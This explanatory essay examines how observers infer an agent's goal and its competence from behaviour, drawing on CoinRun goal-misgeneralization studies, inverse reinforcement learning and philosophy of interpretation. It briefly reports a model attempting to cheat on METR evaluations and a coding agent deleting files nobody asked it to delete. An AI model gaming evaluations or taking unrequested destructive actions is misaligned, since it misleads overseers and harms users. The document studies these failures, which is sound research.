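# The circle between attributing a goal to an agent and judging its competence

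## What is the circle between goal and competence?

The circle between goal and competence is a difficulty in explaining the behaviour of agents, whether people, animals or computer programs. Observers can't judge an agent's competence without a goal to judge it against. But they usually infer the goal from what the agent's behaviour is good at achieving, which is already a judgement of competence. The video game CoinRun provides a small example with published measurements.

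### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well learning programs perform on levels they were not trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level and must cross obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle kills the character.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of the game using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour to increase the reward it collects. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin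 to a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and put a number on the outcome. Over 50,000 levels with a moved coin, their agent got the coin in 59.13%. That looks like moderate success until one sees the comparison: a crude program that picked at random among a few rightward moves got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained agent's better handling of monsters and lava, and they show a run in which it jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Their paper promotes a proprietary training method of their own, and they used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues, so the two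 sets of rates are not comparable.)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also replicated the experiment, then made the coin invisible as a check. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been reaching coins by accident. However, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would run past it, and their agent did so less often, so it may have been slightly drawn to the coin.

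Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin. They call getting the coin the *intended objective* and moving right the *behavioral objective*. They call this pattern *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent does nothing sensible.

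Another description of the same runs is that the agent pursues coins, as its training rewarded it for doing, but is bad at it once the coin moves. The paper's introduction suggests a version of this when it remarks that an agent trained on a fixed coin might not recognise the coin elsewhere, since failing to recognise something is ordinarily a lack of skill. The footage looks the same whether the agent is skilfully pursuing the end of the level or trying and failing to get the coin.

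### Two scores for the same runs

An agent's *policy* is the rule, learned or built in, that maps its situation to its actions. In CoinRun, it maps what is on the screen to a move. The agent's *goal* is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, that its behaviour aims at. A *reward function* expresses a goal in numbers by giving a value to each state or action, such as 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. *Competence* is how well an agent achieves a stated goal across a stated range of situations. *Capability* is what the agent would achieve on a task if it tried, whether or not it does try.

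In an invented example with rounder numbers than the real experiment, somebody moves the coin and an agent plays 100 runs, each of which continues after the agent touches the coin. The agent touches the coin in 20 runs and reaches the end of the level in 95. Its competence is 20% if its goal is the coin and 95% if its goal is the end of the level. Two observers can therefore agree about every step of every run and still differ by 75 percentage points when they judge its competence. The agent must have done both in at least 15 runs (20 + 95 − 100), so most of its coin successes would look the same if it had been heading for the end.

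If the observer chooses a goal *because* the agent scores well on it, the high score can't then show that the agent is competent, since the selection guaranteed it. The goal with the higher score may well be the right guess about what the agent is pursuing. But with a long enough list of candidates, the observer can find a goal on which any given policy scores well. "Touch the ground at least once" presumably scores 100 out of 100 and beats both the coin and the end. The online post *Focus*, which proposes a way to measure how hard a system is trying, runs into the extreme case, a goal that counts every possible state as a success and so fits every policy perfectly. Shah and colleagues guard against this by asking for a *non-trivial* task on which the model scores close to the optimum. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which tasks are trivial, and the observer can't settle that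 from the runs.

The same runs can give very different competence scores depending on what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model attempted to cheat in some runs. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when those attempts were scored as failures, more than 270 hours when they were scored as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when they were discarded. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The parallel with the coin is loose, since the choice here is about what counts as success on an assigned task and only indirectly about what the model was aiming at.

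### A circle of definition and a circle of evidence

Written out as a procedure, the circle has two steps:

1. To judge an agent's competence, take its goal and measure how well the agent achieves it.
2. To find an agent's goal, ask which goal its behaviour achieves competently.

Researchers do use the second step. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods meant to stop agents from learning the wrong goal. To show that a low score on the true goal reflects a wrong goal rather than incapacity, it checks that the policy scores well on a proxy goal. In a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the proxy is hard to define, so the paper counts keys instead. The relevant levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. This check is reasonable and much better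 than none, but it would misclassify an agent that was pursuing some third goal badly, because that agent would score low on both the true goal and the proxy and be judged incapable.

The procedure is open to two different objections, one of which concerns meaning. Suppose "the agent's goal" is defined as whatever the agent is competent at, and "competent" is defined as good at achieving its goal. Then each definition contains the other term, and an agent cannot, by definition, be bad at what it is trying to do, which can't be right. *Focus* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, but it would seem no less directed at winning.

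The other complaint concerns evidence. Even if "goal" and "competence" have separate meanings, an observer may be able to learn about one only by making assumptions about the other. The observer then needs more facts, or facts of a different kind, rather than the better definitions that a circle of definition would require.

Better definitions avoid the circle. The definition of competence given above refers to a *stated* goal, whoever states it, so it can be applied without knowing the agent's own goal. The agent in the invented example is 20% competent at getting the coin and 95% competent at reaching the end, whatever it aims at. Shah and colleagues break the circle at another point. Their definition of goals depends on capability, but they define capability without reference to goals. They count a model as capable of a task if it can perform the task well after a little tuning, compared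 with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a small amount of further training. They count the model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it can pass for doing that task well.

They call this definition of capability provisional, and they allow several goals to fit the same behaviour. The definition also implies that an agent that earnestly attempts something difficult and fails has no goal of attempting it. Some philosophers would gladly accept this implication. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Under this strategy, an attribution is justified by its usefulness for prediction.

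The definitions leave the problem of evidence unsolved. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. So whether the CoinRun agent is a true case depends on whether it could readily fetch a moved coin, and watching it fail to fetch one does not show whether it could.

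### Two unknowns and one equation

Two unknowns that depend on each other can still be determined if there is enough independent information. Suppose we know only that x + y = 10. We need y to find x and x to find y, and many pairs fit, including (9, 1), (7, 3) and (2, 8). If we also know that x − y = 4, each unknown still depends on the other, but only (7, 3) fits both equations. The second equation helps because it is independent of the first. Adding 2x + 2y = 20 instead would rule out no pairs, because it is just the first equation doubled.

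The runs in the invented example are like the first equation. They limit which goal and level of competence can go together (good at reaching the end, or bad at getting the coin), but they don't determine either one. Another thousand runs of the same sort would make the figures of 20% and 95% more precise, but both pairs would still fit. This is called *underdetermination*, which means that several incompatible attributions fit all the evidence.

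The two goals were even harder to tell apart during the original training, because getting the coin and getting to the end required the same actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers the general case of two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some other situation, however, every policy that is optimal for one goal is very bad for the other. A training process that may output any agent skilled at the intended goal in training may then output an agent that is skilled at the other goal everywhere, and the agent's performance in training would not reveal this. Theorems about splitting a policy into a reward function and a "planner", the function that turns rewards into actions, show that the underdetermination goes further.

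A second equation would be a fact that differs depending on whether the agent is seeking the end or is seeking the coin and failing. The observer would also have to be able to establish this fact without first deciding between the two. *Observation*, which records what the agent does in circumstances the observer has left alone, may never turn up such a fact. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the environment, the instructions or the agent's internals, made to see how behaviour responds. It is one way to run a *counterfactual test*, a test of what the agent would do if some fact, such as the place of the reward, were different. The study of causes also separates observation from intervention. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, recall that probabilities alone do not show that a disease causes its symptoms and not the other way round, and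 that causal models add a calculus of interventions for this purpose.

The intervention of moving the coin ruled out an agent that competently seeks coins wherever they lie. Making the coin invisible tested whether the agent steers towards the coins it sees, but clumsily. Such an agent should collect fewer coins when they are invisible, whereas an agent heading for the end should collect as many as before. Shah and colleagues found almost no change, so clumsy steering is a poor explanation. But the test can't distinguish an agent heading for the end from one that seeks coins but can't recognise them away from the wall. The second agent already fails to recognise a moved coin, so hiding it should change nothing.

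The comparison with algebra understates the difficulty, because a further test of an agent can rule out some goals without leaving only one. A goal that seems single may cover several more specific ones. Rajcic and Søgaard mention winning a tennis match, winning it within a certain margin, and winning it in less than a certain time. "The end of the level" likewise covers several goals that training never separated. Langosco and colleagues separated two of them by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent kept going right, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". But the critic, the part of the same trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave evidence for the wall. Its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

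Behaviour does not always provide enough information to separate an agent's goal from its competence, and if the agent has no capability, its behaviour provides no evidence of a goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with cheese in it and a stone in place of the mouse. Because the stone cannot move, behaving randomly and behaving optimally are the same for it, so its behaviour gives no information about whether it is "after" the cheese.

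Inferring an agent's goal or competence from its behaviour often requires an *auxiliary assumption*, a premise that does not come from the behaviour but fixes one of the two well enough to infer the other. Suppose that after a few minutes of further training the CoinRun agent fetched moved coins in 90 runs out of 100. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, it was already capable of fetching them, so its earlier neglect of the coin would count as a wrong goal. The runs don't show whether the training brought out a skill the agent already had or taught it a new one, so the inference has to assume the former. That may be a safe assumption for a few minutes of training but a poor one for a few days.

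### What hangs on the choice

The choice between the two descriptions of the CoinRun agent matters because they predict different things. Suppose the agent becomes better at the game in general, with quicker reactions and safer jumps. An agent heading for the end will reach it more often but collect about as many coins as before, because it gets them only by accident. An agent that seeks the coin but has been held back by clumsiness will collect more coins.

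The two kinds of failure also do different amounts of harm. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, a capability failure that did little harm. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, collected penalties and did far worse than an agent that moves at random, although it could observe the penalties as they came in. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one risks only accidents.

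Incompetence and a wrong goal can likewise call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of what its actions lead to and which outcomes are good. Better predictions help if the agent fails because it predicts poorly, but they may make matters worse if its model of what is good is systematically wrong, since it then plans more competently for the wrong outcomes.

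In CoinRun, the same change to training can correct either a wrong goal or a lack of competence. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But varying the coin's position would teach a new goal to an agent that had been running to the end, and would equally teach recognition to an agent that had only known coins by the wall, so the improvement doesn't show which problem the agent had.

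The pattern of an agent's errors does not reliably show whether its goal or its competence is at fault. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which it describes as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. It suggests that failures dominated by bias should look like misalignment, and failures dominated by variance like industrial accidents. This division is useful for forecasting what sort of trouble to expect, but incompetence can also produce bias. An agent that can never recognise a coin away from the wall errs in the same way every time, so its error is all bias.

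Outside the laboratory, people often rely on a default assumption to decide whether an agent had a different goal or made a mistake. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects reports of AI systems that seem to work against their users, including a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have had an objective that conflicted with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The paper calls the boundary between the two "inherently blurred" and instructs its automated classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. It also predicts that ordinary error will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models grow more capable. The circle then runs in the other direction, because the more competent people believe an agent to be, the more readily they will read its failures as evidence of a different goal.

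## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent wants and how good it is at getting it?

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors and knows that there is a coin behind the right-hand door and nothing behind the left. Over many trials it goes right 80% of the time. Does it want the coin?

To answer, an observer needs a rule that connects values to choices. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value). Here β is the *rationality parameter*, a number for how strongly the agent favours higher-valued actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. If the coin is worth 1 to the agent and the empty room 0, then

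P(right) = e^β / (e^β + 1) = 0.8

so e^β = 4 and β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. On this reading, the agent wants the coin and is fairly good at getting it.

Now suppose the agent wants to avoid the coin, which is therefore worth −1. The same calculation gives β ≈ −1.39. A negative β means that the agent systematically favours the option it values less, so on this reading it is trying to avoid the coin and mostly failing. Both readings give each right turn a probability of 0.8 and each left turn 0.2, so an observer who starts out thinking the coin-seeker 99 times as likely as the coin-avoider will still think so after a million trials. Moving the coin to the left-hand door wouldn't help, since the agent would then go left 80% of the time on both readings. To conclude from the agent's behaviour that it wants the coin, the observer has to assume that β is positive.

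The size of β is uncertain too. The formula contains only the product of β and the coin's value, so a coin worth 2 with β ≈ 0.69 fits as well as a coin worth 10 with β ≈ 0.14. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the agent wants the coin strongly but chooses carelessly, or wants it weakly but chooses carefully. Uncertainty about the size matters less than uncertainty about the sign, because observers who disagree only about the size still agree on what the agent is after.

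*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of the point about extra trials. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same kind of record but require different actions, then any procedure that uses only the record has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them. The procedure gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, and at least one of those chances is 1/2 or less. This holds however long the record is, so only a different kind of evidence, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds, can help.

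### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The formula with β allows for only one kind of bias, a tilt towards or away from higher values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer when the agent's shortcomings may take any form. They have in mind a machine that learns what people want by watching them, and people depart from rationality in many systematic ways.

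Armstrong and Mindermann represent all of an agent's skills and biases by a planner *p*, which turns any reward function *R* into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the agent's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, which means that an agent with that planner and reward would behave exactly as this one does. They also assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is far more than any real observer knows. Any remaining uncertainty therefore can't come from a shortage of data.

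By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and reward function *R* there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. By the same theorem, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. Knowing an agent's behaviour completely therefore rules out no goals and very few planners.

Behaviour doesn't exclude a planner that would produce the same actions whatever a person wanted. Nobody believes people are like this, but the reason for rejecting such a planner has to come from something other than the behaviour.

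Suppose an agent always takes the right-hand door, and only three rewards are possible: it likes the coin, dislikes it or doesn't care. A planner is then a table with one entry, "left" or "right", for each reward. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such tables and so 24 pairs of planner and reward. When the observer sees the agent go right, the entry for the agent's actual reward must be "right", but the observer doesn't know which reward that is. If the agent likes the coin, the entries for the other two rewards are free, which leaves four tables. The count is the same for the other two rewards, so 12 pairs remain, four for each reward. An observer who began with all 24 pairs equally likely still gives each reward a probability of one third.

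The planner specifies a behaviour for every possible reward, but an observer sees its output for only one. To learn its output for another reward, the observer would have to see the same planner pursue a different goal, which is one reason for trying to give agents new goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. They also put it in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is given a reward, the observer must first decide how plausible each planner is, then sum over all planners using those judgements as weights.

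### How costly a wrong guess can be

If the machine goes on to act for the person it has watched, its uncertainty about what they want can lead it to serve them badly. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned, measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which deals with agents that see only a distorted version of their reward. Applied to inferred goals, the theorem implies that if every reward function remains possible, any policy the machine follows will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function.

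An example with two doors shows where the half comes from. Suppose a machine must open one door for somebody, and what is behind each door is worth between −1 and 1 to that person. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the machine opens a door worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always opens the right-hand door risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

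The bound describes the worst case over all rewards. A machine with any sound reason to exclude some rewards can do better, so the bound mainly measures how much such a reason helps.

### Three degenerate explanations

Theorem 1 leaves room for absurd pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three that are compatible with any policy whatever:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The agent wants nothing and carries out π regardless.
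- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the agent does.** The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- **The anti-greedy planner with that same reward made negative.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the agent hates everything it does and does it anyway.

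The anti-greedy pair is compatible with the policy because its two negations cancel out. The same holds for every pair. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* maps each reward to the policy that *p* would produce for the negative of that reward. Applying this double negation to the coin-seeker gives the coin-avoider with β ≈ −1.39.

The agent's competence differs greatly across the three pairs. With zero reward, no policy does better than any other, so the agent has no regret. The greedy agent has no regret either, because it gets the highest reward available at every step. The anti-greedy agent loses a full point every time it acts. The same policy can therefore count as flawless or as a complete failure. The greedy pair is also the extreme case of choosing a goal because the agent scores well on it.

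### Why simplicity does not exclude them

An observer can usually get around results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, Occam's razor, does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

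Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces π, so the simplest compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few extra instructions are enough to build each degenerate pair from π, so none of these pairs is much longer than that program. If the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Similarly, (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) always have nearly the same length, because two minus signs take little space.

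Both results depend on the language the programs are written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the informal version of their theorem is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the results only for "reasonable" languages, in which a handful of basic operations (such as applying a planner to a reward, or negating both) add no more than a small constant to the length. How small that constant must be is a matter of judgement.

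Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A measure that also counts running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as π itself, or the other two pairs, given an additional assumption about how planners read rewards. A measure of the reward's complexity alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a hybrid agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair is any simpler than this hybrid.

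### The part of the argument that is a conjecture

Small differences in length matter because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. An explanation that is 100 bits longer is about 10^30 times less probable. So even if other pairs are close to the minimum, Occam's razor could still find the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong, if that pair happened to be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the sensible pair is well above the minimum. They label this a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

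One argument is that human biases are intricate. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to fix the size of every such bias in every situation, which takes a lot of numerical detail. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, participants sometimes changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to read people's preferences off their behaviour, without finding one.

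The first argument is weak as it stands, because human behaviour is intricate too. The argument works only if the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people produce their behaviour by something like planning towards a reward, that program may well compute the behaviour from the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which contain π, would then be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" all of history with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

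Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is about information on bias. A sensible pair contains the policy and also specifies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. In the degenerate pairs this information is trivial, because the person either never falls short or always falls short by one point. Unless some short rule can derive all the shortfalls from behaviour, the sensible pair has to include them as additional information. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

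The double negation is harder to dismiss by analogy with physics. Occam's razor discards needless minus signs in other fields, but the choice matters little there if both versions of a theory predict the same events. Here, a machine that settled on −*R* would work against the person on every question, and a difference of a few symbols in notation is a weak safeguard against that.

### Assuming that the agent is good at what it does

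Early work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, assumed the agent's competence before inferring its goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suppose that the observed policy is optimal and characterise all the reward functions that would make it so. Under this assumption, an agent that always takes the right-hand door must value what is there at least as much as what is on the left. This rules out the coin-avoider, which wants to avoid the coin behind that door but chooses badly.

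Some ambiguity remains because every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, so behaviour is always consistent with wanting nothing. The early algorithms broke the tie by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, slightly weaken the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Their expert is trying "without necessarily succeeding", and they say they can't guarantee recovering the expert's true reward.

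Another ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which moves reward around without changing which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent walks a corridor of three squares, where stepping onto the last earns 1 point and a point one step later is worth 0.9 of a point now (the *discount rate*). The first step earns 0 and the second earns 1, for a total of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Potential shaping could give the middle square a "potential" of 5 and the others 0, then add to the reward for each step 0.9 times the potential of the square the agent enters, minus the potential of the square it leaves. The first step now earns 4.5 and the second earns 1 − 5 = −4, so the total is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. An agent with the new reward seems to want to reach the middle square and to avoid leaving it, yet it walks the corridor exactly as before.

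*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for noisily optimal agents. If the observer knows the discount rate and how the environment responds to actions, behaviour determines the reward up to a potential of this kind. This ambiguity is much milder than the one in Theorem 1, because the remaining candidates rank policies the same way, at least in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's candidates include exact opposites. Watching an optimal agent in many different environments can rule out more candidates, but it need not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

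Perfect competence, however, hides what the agent thinks of the options it rejects. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning and whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can infer only which action the agent prefers in each state, not how it ranks the rest. Mistakes can be more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole in the path to two rewards. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, but an over-optimistic agent risks it to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward is larger. To infer this, the observer has to know that the agent is optimistic.

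### When the assumed planner is wrong

Real agents rarely match the assumed planner, so it matters how much error the mismatch causes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mismatches are harmless, by the strict standard that the inferred reward must have exactly the same best policies as the true one. An observer who assumes optimality can tolerate no mismatch. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate a fair amount, because the inferred reward has the right best policies as long as the real agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. If the real agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer only has the wrong β, the inferred reward also ranks all policies correctly.

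This last result holds only for positive β. If the agent at the two doors is a coin-seeker, an observer who assumes β = 5 will estimate the coin's value at about 0.28 instead of 1, but will correctly conclude that the agent likes coins. If the agent is really a coin-avoider with β ≈ −1.39, the observer will make the same estimate and wrongly conclude that it likes coins. The theorem does not rule out this error, which is the one that matters most in the two-door example.

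None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which Skalse and Abate find surprising because researchers often choose that number rather arbitrarily. For example, an agent might take 1 point now instead of 2 points ten steps later. If its discount rate is 0.9, the later points are worth about 0.70 now, so the choice is sensible. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.99 would value them at about 1.81 and so mistake the agent's impatience for a special liking for the nearer prize. Skalse and Abate add that nearly correct rates will presumably give nearly correct answers, but they leave that question for later work.

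An agent's beliefs are also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand that loses only if Bob has a pair of tens, which is unlikely. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational for either one, given different beliefs about Bob's cards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that, without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine an agent's reward, beliefs and discount rate together. It also notes that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward can be taken as known, as with a server who simply wants to win the game. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from the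 agent's reward to its whole internal model of the world.

Better models of human behaviour reduce these errors without removing them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think eliminating them will never be realistic outside very narrow domains. They also note that a wrong reward that produces the right behaviour is good enough for imitating an agent, but not for learning its intentions. If a decision can't wait, one may look for a choice that is acceptable under all the rewards that remain possible, an approach that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) develops.

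### Learning an agent's biases from data

An observer could try to learn the agent's planner along with its reward, instead of assuming a particular planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer with the wrong theory of human bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

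The researchers simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network modelled the planner, and the program adjusted both the network and the rewards until together they reproduced the agents' choices. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum *true* reward the plan collected.

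Even if each agent plans in the same way on every grid, its behaviour alone does not determine its reward, because an agent that maximises *r* behaves exactly like one that minimises −*r*. The researchers therefore added one of two assumptions. In one version, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adapted to the agent. In the other, the program learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before it inferred the rewards for 1,000 more.

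| What the program assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one, but the method failed without help. The unaided version scored 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred contained no information about them. The network may have turned into something like the indifferent planner, which would explain this, though the paper doesn't test that explanation. Yet on new grids with different walls, the unaided version predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. So a model can predict behaviour well and be almost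 worthless as an account of what the agent wants.

The neural network itself was a weak point. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal agent but only 8.7% from the noisy version of that agent, so precision helps only when the assumed planner is right. The researchers ran these tests in small simulated worlds and wrote the goals themselves, so they could check the inferred goals against the real ones, which nobody can do with human beings.

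### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often judge each other's goals and failings, and they often agree. Since the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest. In the poker case, they suggest looking at whether Alice reaches her decision from the cards or from Bob's manner, but this assumes that an observer can tell which of her internal states stand for what.

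In the experiments on learned planners, one such assumption, made by starting the network near optimal, raised the average from 2.6% to 86.4%. But the researchers had built most of the simulated agents so that the assumption was true or nearly true of them. For Boltzmann-rational agents, the assumption can be weakened to requiring only that β is positive, meaning that the agent favours what it values over what it doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* obtains guarantees on the error in the inferred reward from a full Boltzmann assumption, but notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is not a good description of a person.

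A positive β is a modest assumption about an agent that gets by in the world, and it rules out the coin-avoider. But it is still an assumption about competence, made before anyone knows the goal, and it leaves several attributions possible. The agent may want the coin strongly and choose carelessly, or want it mildly and choose well, and its reward may differ from the inferred one by any potential. An agent that does better than chance overall may also have a blind spot in one part of life. For example, a gambler who loses money every week may want to win and misjudge the odds, or may simply want the excitement that gambling provides.

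## Is the circle harmless if attributing goals is a matter of interpretation?

People who break a cipher guess the message and the key together. A key is good if it turns the text into a sensible message, and a reading is good if some workable key produces it. This reasoning is circular, but the circle is harmless when the text is long, because a long text usually has only one sensible reading. The circle matters when the text is very short. If every letter stands for some other letter, "XQZ" could be "cat", "dog" or "sun".

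Some philosophers think people attribute goals in much the same way. On this view, called *interpretationism*, an observer assigns beliefs, desires and rationality to an agent all at once and keeps the assignment that makes the best sense of the agent's behaviour. The circle between goal and competence is then part of the method. It is harmless if the behaviour has only one good reading, as a long cipher does, but may be harmful if there are several.

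### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed a view of this kind for speech. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines that you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend calls it a handsome "yawl", which is a similar two-masted boat. Your friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently from you. What he says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, and you can't observe either one separately. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, you assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right, by your own standards, about what is in front of them. So if your friend has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" in his own way.

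Under the principle of charity, we can interpret someone as mistaken about some things only if we agree with them about much else. If someone seemed wrong about nearly everything to do with boats, we would have little reason to think they were talking about boats at all.

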